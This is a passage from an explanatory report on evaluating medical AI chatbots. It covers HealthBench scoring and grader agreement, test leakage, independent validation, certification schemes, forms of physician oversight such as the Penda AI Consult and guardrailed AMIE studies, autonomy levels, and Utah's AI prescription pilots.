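Patients can check anything in the answer that concerns their own experience. They can correct the model's summary if it has the wrong age, medicines or start of symptoms, and they can notice an emergency number from another country. They can follow a citation to see whether the page exists, though the physicians using CORA often failed to notice that a cited passage didn't support the answer. They can also check a warning sign they can see or measure, such as a glucose reading above a stated number.

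Patients usually can't tell which of their symptoms they needed to mention, whether a normal test result is reassuring, or which of three plausible conditions they have. They also can't tell that the model would have given different advice if they had worded the question slightly differently, because they see only the answer they got, as did the person told to lie down in a dark room.

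## External validation of the answers patients receive

Suppose the man with the blood clot has gone home with rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that he takes twice a day for the first three weeks. In the second week he forgets his morning tablet and asks a chatbot whether to take two in the evening. The chatbot tells him never to double a dose of a blood thinner and to take the next tablet as usual. That is sound advice for warfarin, an older blood thinner, but the standard instructions for rivaroxaban in those first weeks are to make up the missed tablet the same day, taking two together if necessary.

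People use the word "validation" for three different ways of checking a reply like this:

- In a developer's own test, the company scores its model on questions it has chosen. The reply could pass, because doubling a dose of warfarin is a well-known mistake and the reply avoids it.
- In an independent test, also called external validation, people outside the company try the product on new cases and users and count the errors. The product could pass even though this reply is wrong, so long as such errors are rare.
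- In a check of a single answer, a clinician looks at this reply for this patient, or someone compares it with a guideline. A pharmacist who can see the prescription would reject it. Someone who looked up warfarin would approve it.

The results can also be reversed. A woman on warfarin might get the same reply, and her pharmacist would rightly approve it. The product might still fail an independent test because it rarely asks which blood thinner people take. The developer's test might also mark the reply down for not mentioning her next blood test, even though she did the right thing after reading it.

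### HealthBench, a developer's test

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known developer-built test for health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message the model must answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

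Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / highest possible points.

GPT-4.1, a language model, judges whether the reply meets each criterion. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar grader. That grader must explain its judgement as well as give a score, and the reply need not include every example that a criterion lists after "such as".

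Physicians judged tens of thousands of the same items, so we can compare the grader with them. They decided that the reply met the criterion 77 percent of the time, so a useless grader that always answered "met" would agree with them equally often. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The useless grader would score about 0.44. Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 items, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.681.

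The automatic grader grades answers about as well as a physician, partly because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5 percent of items, and on 25.8 percent of those about sending emergencies to hospital. Missing context more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, so clearer test cases could reduce the disagreement. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over thousands of criteria, but a preference that every grader shares does not, which is a reason to worry when one company supplies the test, the grader and the model.

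HealthBench measures skills that exam questions leave out, such as whether the model asks for missing facts and acknowledges weak evidence. But its scoring lets a reply's strengths offset dangerous errors. Suppose a perfect reply about a missed warfarin dose would earn 40 points. A reply that earns 36 points but loses 8 for recommending a double dose scores 28, or 70 percent. A safe reply that omits 12 points' worth of detail gets the same score. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a newer test, avoids this by giving the lowest of five grades to any conversation with a critical error.

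*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, criticizes HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without tying them to guidelines or to the strength of the evidence. This criticism is fair for questions that guidelines cover, but patients also ask many that guidelines don't. The larger omission is that no patient reads the replies and decides what to do, so HealthBench can't detect when a reply that earns full marks would leave a patient confused.

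HealthBench Professional tests replies to clinicians instead. It has 525 tasks that OpenAI selected from 15,079 candidate conversations, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released the benchmark with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified US physicians and some other professionals. The scores below come from *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

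| Who or what wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The product leads the physicians by 15.3 points, but the model alone leads by only 4.4, so most of the lead comes from whatever OpenAI built around the model. Testing the model alone is therefore a poor substitute for testing the product people use. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that it has a conflict of interest because it built the test and then ran its own models on it. The test also overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so the score of 59.0 isn't an estimate of quality in ordinary use.

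### Cases the model has seen before

Leakage happens when test questions and their answers end up in the text a developer uses to train a model. The model may then reproduce a published answer that it couldn't have worked out. HealthBench and MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, are both public, so a developer can collect them by accident when gathering text from the web. A developer can also tune a model to score higher on a public test without copying any answers.

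*LiveMedBench* (Yan, 2026) collects new cases from online medical communities every week because a model can't have trained on cases that appeared after its training cutoff. Of 38 models, 84 percent did worse on cases from after their cutoff.

Not all of that drop has to be leakage, since newer cases may be harder or involve newer treatments. A second model whose training data includes both the earlier and the later cases helps to separate the two:

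leakage ≈ (older model's drop from earlier to later cases) − (newer model's drop on the same cases).

If the older model falls from 60 to 50 percent and the newer one from 70 to 66 percent, about 4 points of the older model's 10-point drop come from harder cases and about 6 from leakage. This assumes that both sets of cases are about equally common in the newer model's training data. Leakage varies from test to test, and there was little sign of it on the *New England Journal* cases.

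Test cases don't stay new, so *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces its cases twice a year with recent case reports. This doesn't help if the product being tested can search the web, because it could find a case report the day it appears. Private cases avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them. MedHELM, a large set of medical evaluations, draws 14 of its 37 datasets from private or Stanford-made sources.

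### Why someone else should do the testing

The argument for independent testing has four premises:

1. Patients act on the answers.
2. They can't reliably detect errors.
3. Developers choose tests that favour their products.
4. Products change after testing.

Many patients use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, so some clearly act on the answers. Others, like many people in the Oxford trial, pay little attention to them. But if one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day did something different because of a wrong answer, that would be 40,000 people a day.

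Checking an answer's citations is a poor way to catch errors. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7 percent of the statements that had a citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. An overview's accuracy was also unrelated to whether its citations supported it, so a patient who checked every link would have learned little about whether to trust the answer.

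Clinicians also struggle to judge a model's advice. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient encounters at Kenyan clinics that used a model for advice. When clinicians acted on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. Patients can at least correct mistakes about their own history.

AMBOSS and Doximity both advertise first place on NOHARM, the independent test of harmful advice. Both claims may be true, for different dates or measures, but they don't help a physician choose between the two products. When a *Nature Medicine* paper ranked OpenEvidence, the free chatbot for clinicians, below general models, its makers complained that common test questions had leaked. Yet they also advertise exam results, and *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports a score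 of 100 percent on MedQA, one of the two public tests in the *Nature Medicine* paper. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a score of 0.68 for its own retrieval system on the hard part of HealthBench, against 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5 without retrieval, though it explains that the comparison is uneven.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI made the hard part of HealthBench so difficult that many models of the time scored zero. An independent comparison also produced the same ranking. The *Peer Review File* (2026) for the *Nature Medicine* paper shows that a reviewer objected to using OpenAI's test and grader to evaluate OpenAI's model. The researchers then had 12 physicians rate answers to 100 real questions from clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, without knowing which model or tool wrote each answer. General models scored 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, while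 the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 3.24 and 3.17. The questions came from clinicians who were already using a GPT chatbot, which may have favoured general models slightly.

The fourth premise is the easiest to confirm. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the time between a model's release and the publication of a study on it grew from 1.33 quarters (four months) to 6.08 (18 months), and that 62 percent of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. ChatGPT, for example, has changed since Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its health version in January 2026. In June, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that the free version had a new default model, which OpenAI had evaluated on its own health tests. A month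 later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records.

The newer versions are probably better, but a test of the old one can't show by how much. The argument also holds without the third premise, because even a scrupulous developer can pick a test that misses the important errors, and patients wouldn't know.

### What a sound test would contain

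Testers should use questions that people really typed, from a sample that resembles the product's users. If a quarter of users are over 65 or write in a second language, the same should be true of a quarter of the sample. Testers should use the same app as the public and record the date, the model version and any search tools. They should also recruit participants, preferably people who have the symptom at the time, and a comparison group that does whatever it would normally do. The Oxford study showed that simulated patients are not an adequate substitute for real participants. Testers should measure what people decide after reading the reply.

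The test's format also matters. The January test of ChatGPT Health banned clarifying questions and, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, required the model to state a numerical confidence score, which ordinary users don't ask for.

Errors need weights for severity, which the testers should fix before they see any results. If a product makes n₁ minor errors and n₂ severe ones per 1,000 conversations, and a severe error counts as much as 100 minor ones, then

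weighted harm = n₁ + 100n₂.

A product with 30 minor errors and one severe error, weighted at 100, scores 130. Another with 60 minor errors and no severe ones scores 60, although it is wrong almost twice as often. The weight of 100 is a value judgement, and reasonable people would choose different numbers. But without weights, it is hard to interpret a claim like "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks", which Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, put in the headline of a report on OpenAI's November launch of new healthcare tools.

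Severe errors are rare, so finding them takes many conversations. If testers see none in n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 conversations without a severe error, and another 3,000 for each language or age group assessed separately. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder 2026), a physician asked the chatbot 37 questions and found both right and wrong answers. This kind of test is good at finding faults but can't rule them out, because even 37 perfect answers would have been compatible with an error rate of 8 percent.

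Testers should publish the failures along with the score. The data from the ChatGPT Health test were public, so OpenAI could rerun it. Kucharski quotes the company's finding that the model asked for more context in over 80 percent of the worrying cases once it was allowed to. Publishing failed questions leaks them, so testers would have to replace them.

After an update, testers can rerun the stored questions within days to check whether the replies have become worse, but this won't show whether patients understand them. A new test with people makes sense when the developer changes how the product asks questions or presents its advice.

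Drug companies also run most of the trials of their own products, so a developer's involvement doesn't by itself make a test worthless. The difference is that a drug company must commit to its outcomes in advance and show regulators the data, and it then sells the same molecule it tested. Regulators and physicians keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug is on sale, because a trial of a few thousand people will miss rare ones.

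Diagnostic tests are a closer comparison. The maker of a D-dimer test measures how often it is positive in people with and without a clot, and the result doesn't depend on how the physician phrases the request. A chatbot's answer does depend on phrasing, which makes it more like a home test kit. The maker of a home kit has to show that the chemistry works in a laboratory and that ordinary people can take the sample and read the result correctly. Unlike the kit, whose design stays fixed after that testing, a chatbot can change overnight.

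### Who tests and certifies in 2026

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, sets out material for a broad test. Its supplement compares nine benchmarks, which cover abilities such as revising a judgement, avoiding harm, reading X-rays and carrying out tasks in a hospital's record system. None of the benchmarks has patients use the AI system. The comment notes that a system with a nearly perfect score on multiple-choice questions may still do badly when new information conflicts with old. It also cautions that success on written cases does not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

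The ARiSE Healthcare Network, a collaboration of clinicians and researchers at academic medical centres that began in 2024, already runs a test with almost the same name. Its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* uses NOHARM and lists a script concordance test as coming soon, both of which are among the comment's nine. A developer gives the testers access to its model for at least 72 hours. Software sends the cases to the model, several language models grade the replies against specialists' criteria, and people review the results before publication. A full run of a large model costs roughly $125 to $400.

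This testing is independent and cheap. But the cases are generalists' questions to specialists, written in clinical language, so a good result is only indirect evidence about replies to patients. The developer also supplies the connection to the model, and the model tested this way may not behave exactly like the product on a patient's phone.

Most certification schemes examine organisations or standards of practice instead of replies:

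- The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has a new AI certification for care providers, from large health systems to small rural clinics, as Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports. It doesn't protect a patient who opens ChatGPT at home.
- URAC, another US accreditor, accredits both developers and users of health AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Consumer Technology Association has a standard for predictive health AI that includes testing before and during deployment.
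- The Coalition for Health AI planned a testing framework and a consumer label, like a nutrition label, for health-advice chatbots. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* limits it to "non-clinical health information", which would seem to leave out diagnosis.
- TEF-Health, a European testing facility, lets developers test products under real conditions, including with patients. IPI Academy's *Ensuring Trust Through Reliable Testing for Healthcare Chatbots* explains that the European Commission pays half its costs for five years, after which it has to support itself.

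TEF-Health comes closest to what patients need, but developers have to choose to use it. In Britain, 115 health charities and other organisations have asked the government for minimum safety standards and continued monitoring of AI health information. Patient Information Forum's *Open letter* also asks that AI systems prioritise accredited sources. Better sources would help, but they wouldn't have helped the man on rivaroxaban, because a chatbot could cite an accredited page about warfarin and still give him the same wrong reply.

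### Delay, cost and products with no medical purpose

Developers can reasonably object that a product will have changed by the time anyone finishes testing it. This has been true of most randomised trials so far, mainly because of the choice of model, according to Bin Tareaf and colleagues. Among studies of models still under development, randomised trials were no more out of date than other designs. Researchers could start with a current model and rerun the stored questions after each update.

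Testing before release also keeps a useful product from people who have no other source of advice. A large company can easily afford at least the automated tests, but months of delay would be a real loss. Staged release avoids much of that delay. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026 and to US users generally in late July. Independent testers could have used those six months without further delaying anyone's access, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did. Companies could invite such testers at the start of each limited release.

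A harder objection to external validation is that a general chatbot has no fixed medical use to test. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit safety organisation, ranked chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard for 2026, noting that general models are neither designed nor regulated for health care. The same is true of general search engines, and nobody demanded a trial before people used them to look up symptoms.

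Developers treat health as an expected use. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on an October update to its general models, has a section on HealthBench. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes another test, which OpenAI built with more than 80 mental health experts. If a company can define the use well enough to test it, outsiders can too. They could start with the single decision that matters most, whether someone with a new symptom needs care today, and compare the chatbot with a search engine.

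### When to have one answer checked

Even a product that passes every test will give some patients wrong answers, and physicians can't check every answer. Checking one reply for each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users, at two minutes per reply, would take about 170,000 physicians a full working day.

Checking a chatbot's answer with a clinician makes the most sense before doing something that is hard to undo. Patients should ask before they stop a medicine or change its dose because of a chatbot's reply, and before they decide that a new or worsening symptom can wait. They should check more readily for a baby, during pregnancy or for someone with several illnesses. A pharmacist can settle many questions about medicines the same day, including what to do about a missed tablet. Nobody with crushing chest pain, trouble breathing or signs of a stroke should wait for a check, whatever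 the chatbot advised.

Physicians have no duty to vet a stranger's chatbot reply. When a physician's own patient brings one to a visit, she must address the medical question behind it, as she would if a newspaper had raised it. She may not have time in a short appointment, and many patients never mention the chatbot. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public how to use these tools, which would also reduce the number of replies that need checking.

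If a chatbot's answer is wrong because the patient's question left out a fact, a clinician who reads only the answer may overlook the same fact. It is better for the patient to describe the problem in their own words first, then show the clinician the question they typed and the chatbot's answer.

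## Forms of physician oversight, and when they may be relaxed

A company or hospital that lets a model advise patients has to decide which outputs a physician sees, when she sees them and what she can do about them. Her oversight is effective only if she has four things:

- **Information.** She can see what the patient told the model, the relevant parts of the record and the model's answer, and she can ask the patient a question.
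- **Competence.** She knows the field well enough to recognise a wrong answer.
- **Time.** She has long enough to read the case, and to look something up if it seems odd.
- **Authority.** She can change or stop the output before it affects the patient, and nobody penalises her for doing so.

Requiring a physician to sign every output can fail all four. Suppose a dermatologist signs 300 of a model's prescription renewals in three hours, or one every 36 seconds. Her screen shows the drug and dose but not the patient's answers. Many of the drugs are for depression or heart failure, which she hasn't treated since her training. The software sends each prescription to the pharmacy before adding it to her queue. Her c in the review formula is close to zero, so patients get whatever the model decided. Her signatures also create a misleading record of 100 percent agreement between physician and model.

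Utah has a pilot agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's licensing division will not act against a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deals directly with the patient or another provider. The pilot separately requires physicians to review renewals.

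### Five ways to divide the work

Physicians already oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, sometimes by co-signing their prescriptions and sometimes by auditing their charts. The same methods can work for a model, but they differ greatly in how much physician time they take and which errors they catch. The table compares them for a hypothetical service with 1,000 cases a week, in which the model makes 20 harmful errors. A physician needs three minutes to review a case and spots half of the errors in the cases she reviews.

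| Form of oversight | What happens | Physician time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Nothing reaches the patient until a physician approves it | 50 hours | 10 errors stopped |
| Review afterwards | The model acts, and a physician reads every case later | 50 hours | 10 errors found, some too late |
| Sampled audit | A physician reads a random 10 percent afterwards | 5 hours | About 1 error found |
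| Escalation | A physician first sees only the 10 percent of cases flagged as uncertain or dangerous, which contain 12 of the errors | 5 hours | 6 errors stopped |
| Physician first | A physician decides every case in ten minutes, and the model flags problems | 167 hours | The model catches some of the physician's errors |

Reviewing a model's answers after patients receive them takes physicians as much time as approving them beforehand. It protects patients less, but they don't have to wait for an answer. Later review works for errors that take days to do harm, such as a slightly too high dose of a daily tablet. It does not help someone having a heart attack whom the model has told to stay at home.

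A sampled audit stops almost no errors, but it lets the service estimate how often the model is wrong and decide whether it needs stricter oversight. Escalation makes much better use of the same five hours, but only if the flags are good. Eight of the 20 errors are in unflagged cases, and the service would never learn about them unless it also audited some of those cases. It therefore makes sense for most services to use both.

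*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a division much like the one Rajpurkar suggested, with set criteria for which cases the AI handles alone. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two services that already combine these forms. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This is close to live supervision, so the service can only grow as fast as Alan finds practitioners.

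### Guardrailed AMIE: approval before release

Vedadi and colleagues built a version of Google's AMIE that questions the patient but gives no individual advice. A second program reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft side by side. She can edit the note and the draft before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

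The researchers tested this arrangement on 60 scenarios with patient actors. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same ban on giving advice. A separate group of 20 physicians with more experience then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a person or AMIE had taken the history.

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because few are used to typing a history while withholding their opinion, and they had no training in doing so. Physicians spent about 40 percent less time reviewing an AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The saving in a real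 clinic could be smaller, because this comparison is across two studies and a text consultation is probably slower than a spoken one.

Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5 percent of the time, so this is moderately good evidence that the edits did harm on balance. The raters may also have wanted something different from the note than the physicians did. Many of the edits just shortened it, for instance by deleting AMIE's reasons for its list of diagnoses.

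These reviewers had most of what effective oversight requires. They were experienced, could read the whole conversation and had the final say. But they had no easy way to ask the patient questions, and they complained about this in interviews. They also found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

Approval worked well against invented or misremembered facts. AMIE's notes contained these about as often as the clinicians' did, and in one case the system overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen, so it ranked an inflamed gallbladder too low. The reviewing physicians consistently corrected such errors, according to Vedadi and colleagues. A physician can check a fact against the transcript in seconds, but to improve a ranked list of diagnoses she has to reason better than the model. A hospital that uses approval before release should probably ask its physicians to concentrate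 on the facts, missing tests and whether the patient needs urgent care.

### AI Consult: the clinician decides and the model checks

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, AI checks the clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see the patients and make the decisions. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and the clinician can choose whether to open a yellow warning. A red warning pops up and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can still reject the advice.

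In the earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the redesign concerned timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red warnings about gaps in the history, and people who see too many warnings learn to dismiss them without reading them.

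The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, so there was much room for improvement. In the AI group, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians learned from the warnings.

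Nearly all of the study's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool. The reviewers also judged care from the written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than in the care. In follow-up calls, similar shares of patients in the two groups said they were not feeling better (3.8 percent with the tool and 4.3 percent without).

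Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran the randomised trial that Ranji cited for its lack of effect on treatment failure, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool might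 still help a little.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases and partly in 57.3 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 percent. A better model would not have helped much in those cases, because the clinicians already had sound advice.

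A physician-first arrangement can still catch things that a model alone would miss. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred an infant with a congenital heart defect to a specialist. The model could not have heard the murmur, but Njeri credits the AI Consult tool with helping her find it and believes she would otherwise have sent the child home.

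This arrangement saves no clinician time. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four cents a patient, so a clinic that already has enough clinicians loses little by adding it, but the arrangement doesn't help patients who have no clinician to see.

### Reviewing a single output

Pan (2026) notes that hallucinations are fluent, so checking whether an answer reads well is a poor way to review it. A more careful review has four steps. Suppose a model has taken a history from the man with the blood clot and drafted a diagnosis of strained chest muscle, citing a guideline.

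1. **Record a judgement first.** Before opening the draft, the physician reads the transcript and writes down "possible embolism, needs a CT scan."
2. **Open the cited source.** The guideline turns out to cover chest pain that gets worse when someone presses on the sore spot, which nobody has checked.
3. **Look for what is missing.** She compares the draft with a short list of the causes of chest pain that can kill. It doesn't mention the flight or the swollen calf, and it recommends no test for a clot.
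4. **Settle the disagreement by a rule set in advance.** Her clinic's rule is that if either she or the model suspects a condition that could kill within days, the patient gets a test for it unless a specific finding already rules it out. The man gets his scan.

No trial seems to have tested these steps one at a time. In the CORA study and the study of rare orthopaedic diseases, every physician answered before seeing the model's answer, so neither study can show whether answering first helps. Answering first isn't sufficient, since physicians in the CORA study still gave up some right answers for the model's wrong ones. They also often misjudged the model's citations, so opening the source is useful only if the physician looks for the sentence that supports the advice.

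The NOHARM results support checking a model's plan for omissions, but nobody has shown that a checklist helps physicians find them. The rule for disagreements is also untested. In the closest trial, physicians saw a traffic light based on other models' ratings, which gave them an outside signal about when to doubt the advice. A rule that always favours more testing would also lead to unnecessary tests. If a model suspected an embolism in every patient with chest pain, the clinic in the example would scan nearly all of them.

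A physician can't do all this in 36 seconds. Clinics should reserve the full procedure for outputs whose errors would be hard to undo, and use a quicker check of the facts for the rest.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much review a model needs depends on what it can do without approval. Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, proposed a five-level scale. The examples in the table, all about acne, are invented.

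| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The AI explains how acne creams work |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a cream, and the physician writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the prescription, and a physician must approve it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends prescriptions from a fixed list, and nobody approves the individual case |
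| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It treats the patient for months and changes the plan as the skin responds |

A level applies to one action in one workflow, not to a whole product, so the same model could be at A3 for sending appointment reminders and A1 for diagnosis. By these definitions, AI Consult is at A1, and guardrailed AMIE is at A2 when it drafts a message for the physician to send.

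The most important boundary is between A2 and A3, where the AI starts to act without approval of each case. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The dermatologist who signs 300 renewals in three hours doesn't meet that standard, so a service that claims to be at A2 because she signs everything is operating at A3.

The scale describes how much authority an AI has, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. An AI at A3 that prescribes a mild cream could easily do less harm than one at A1 that advises on chest pain. Liu and Liu also write that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. Their article is a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign a system to the same level.

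### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI moves from A2 to A3 after the 100th patient, when prescriptions start to go out before a physician has seen them. After the 500th patient, physicians review fewer decisions, but the AI stays at A3.

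Would 500 patients without an error be enough evidence to stop reviewing everyone? The limit of about 3/n from the previous section applies here too. It comes from the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases when the true error rate is p, set to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If she notices only a share c of them, the limit after n patients is 3/(cn). CORA's physicians corrected about a third of its wrong answers, and the last column shows the limit for a reviewer who catches that share.

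| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Highest likely rate if the reviewer spots every error | If she spots a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

A single error doesn't have to end the pilot, but it weakens the evidence. One error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.6 to about 0.9 percent.

A review of this size is very likely to miss rare errors. If the AI makes a grave error once in every 1,000 patients, the chance that one will occur is only 10 percent among the first 100 patients and 39 percent among the first 500. The pilot would probably reach its last stage without a grave error. By the time the service had treated 100,000 people, about 100 of them would have suffered one.

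For acne creams, 500 cases may still be enough, because most wrong choices would mean irritated skin or a few weeks of a cream that doesn't work. The restricted list protects patients more than the review does, because it limits the harm the AI can do when it is wrong. The most important errors to look for are mistaking another skin condition for acne and giving a pregnant patient a cream that physicians advise against in pregnancy, if the list includes one. Reviewers could check every case with a warning sign of either error and sample the rest.

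The same 500 cases would be far too few for a service that decides whether chest pain is an emergency. If the public would accept one missed emergency in 10,000 patients, the developer would need 30,000 reviewed cases without a miss. Measuring the effect on health takes even more cases. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

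The first 500 patients must also resemble later ones. People who sign up early for an AI acne service may be younger and healthier than those who join once it is well known. An outside check would help, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share data with state-vetted outside auditors if names are removed.

### Renewing prescriptions, and the physicians' objections

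Utah's pilot with Doctronic, which began in January 2026, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 drugs that it can renew, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Renewing prescriptions isn't necessarily safer than issuing new ones, because the list of drugs here is much longer, and stopping or wrongly continuing some of them can do much more harm than an unsuitable acne cream.

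The Utah pilot relaxes physician oversight of AI prescription renewals in phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) described the pilot at its launch as prescribing with "no doctor required". In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. In every phase, the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI refused the reporter's request and offered a video call with a doctor. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription, so the referral was reasonable.

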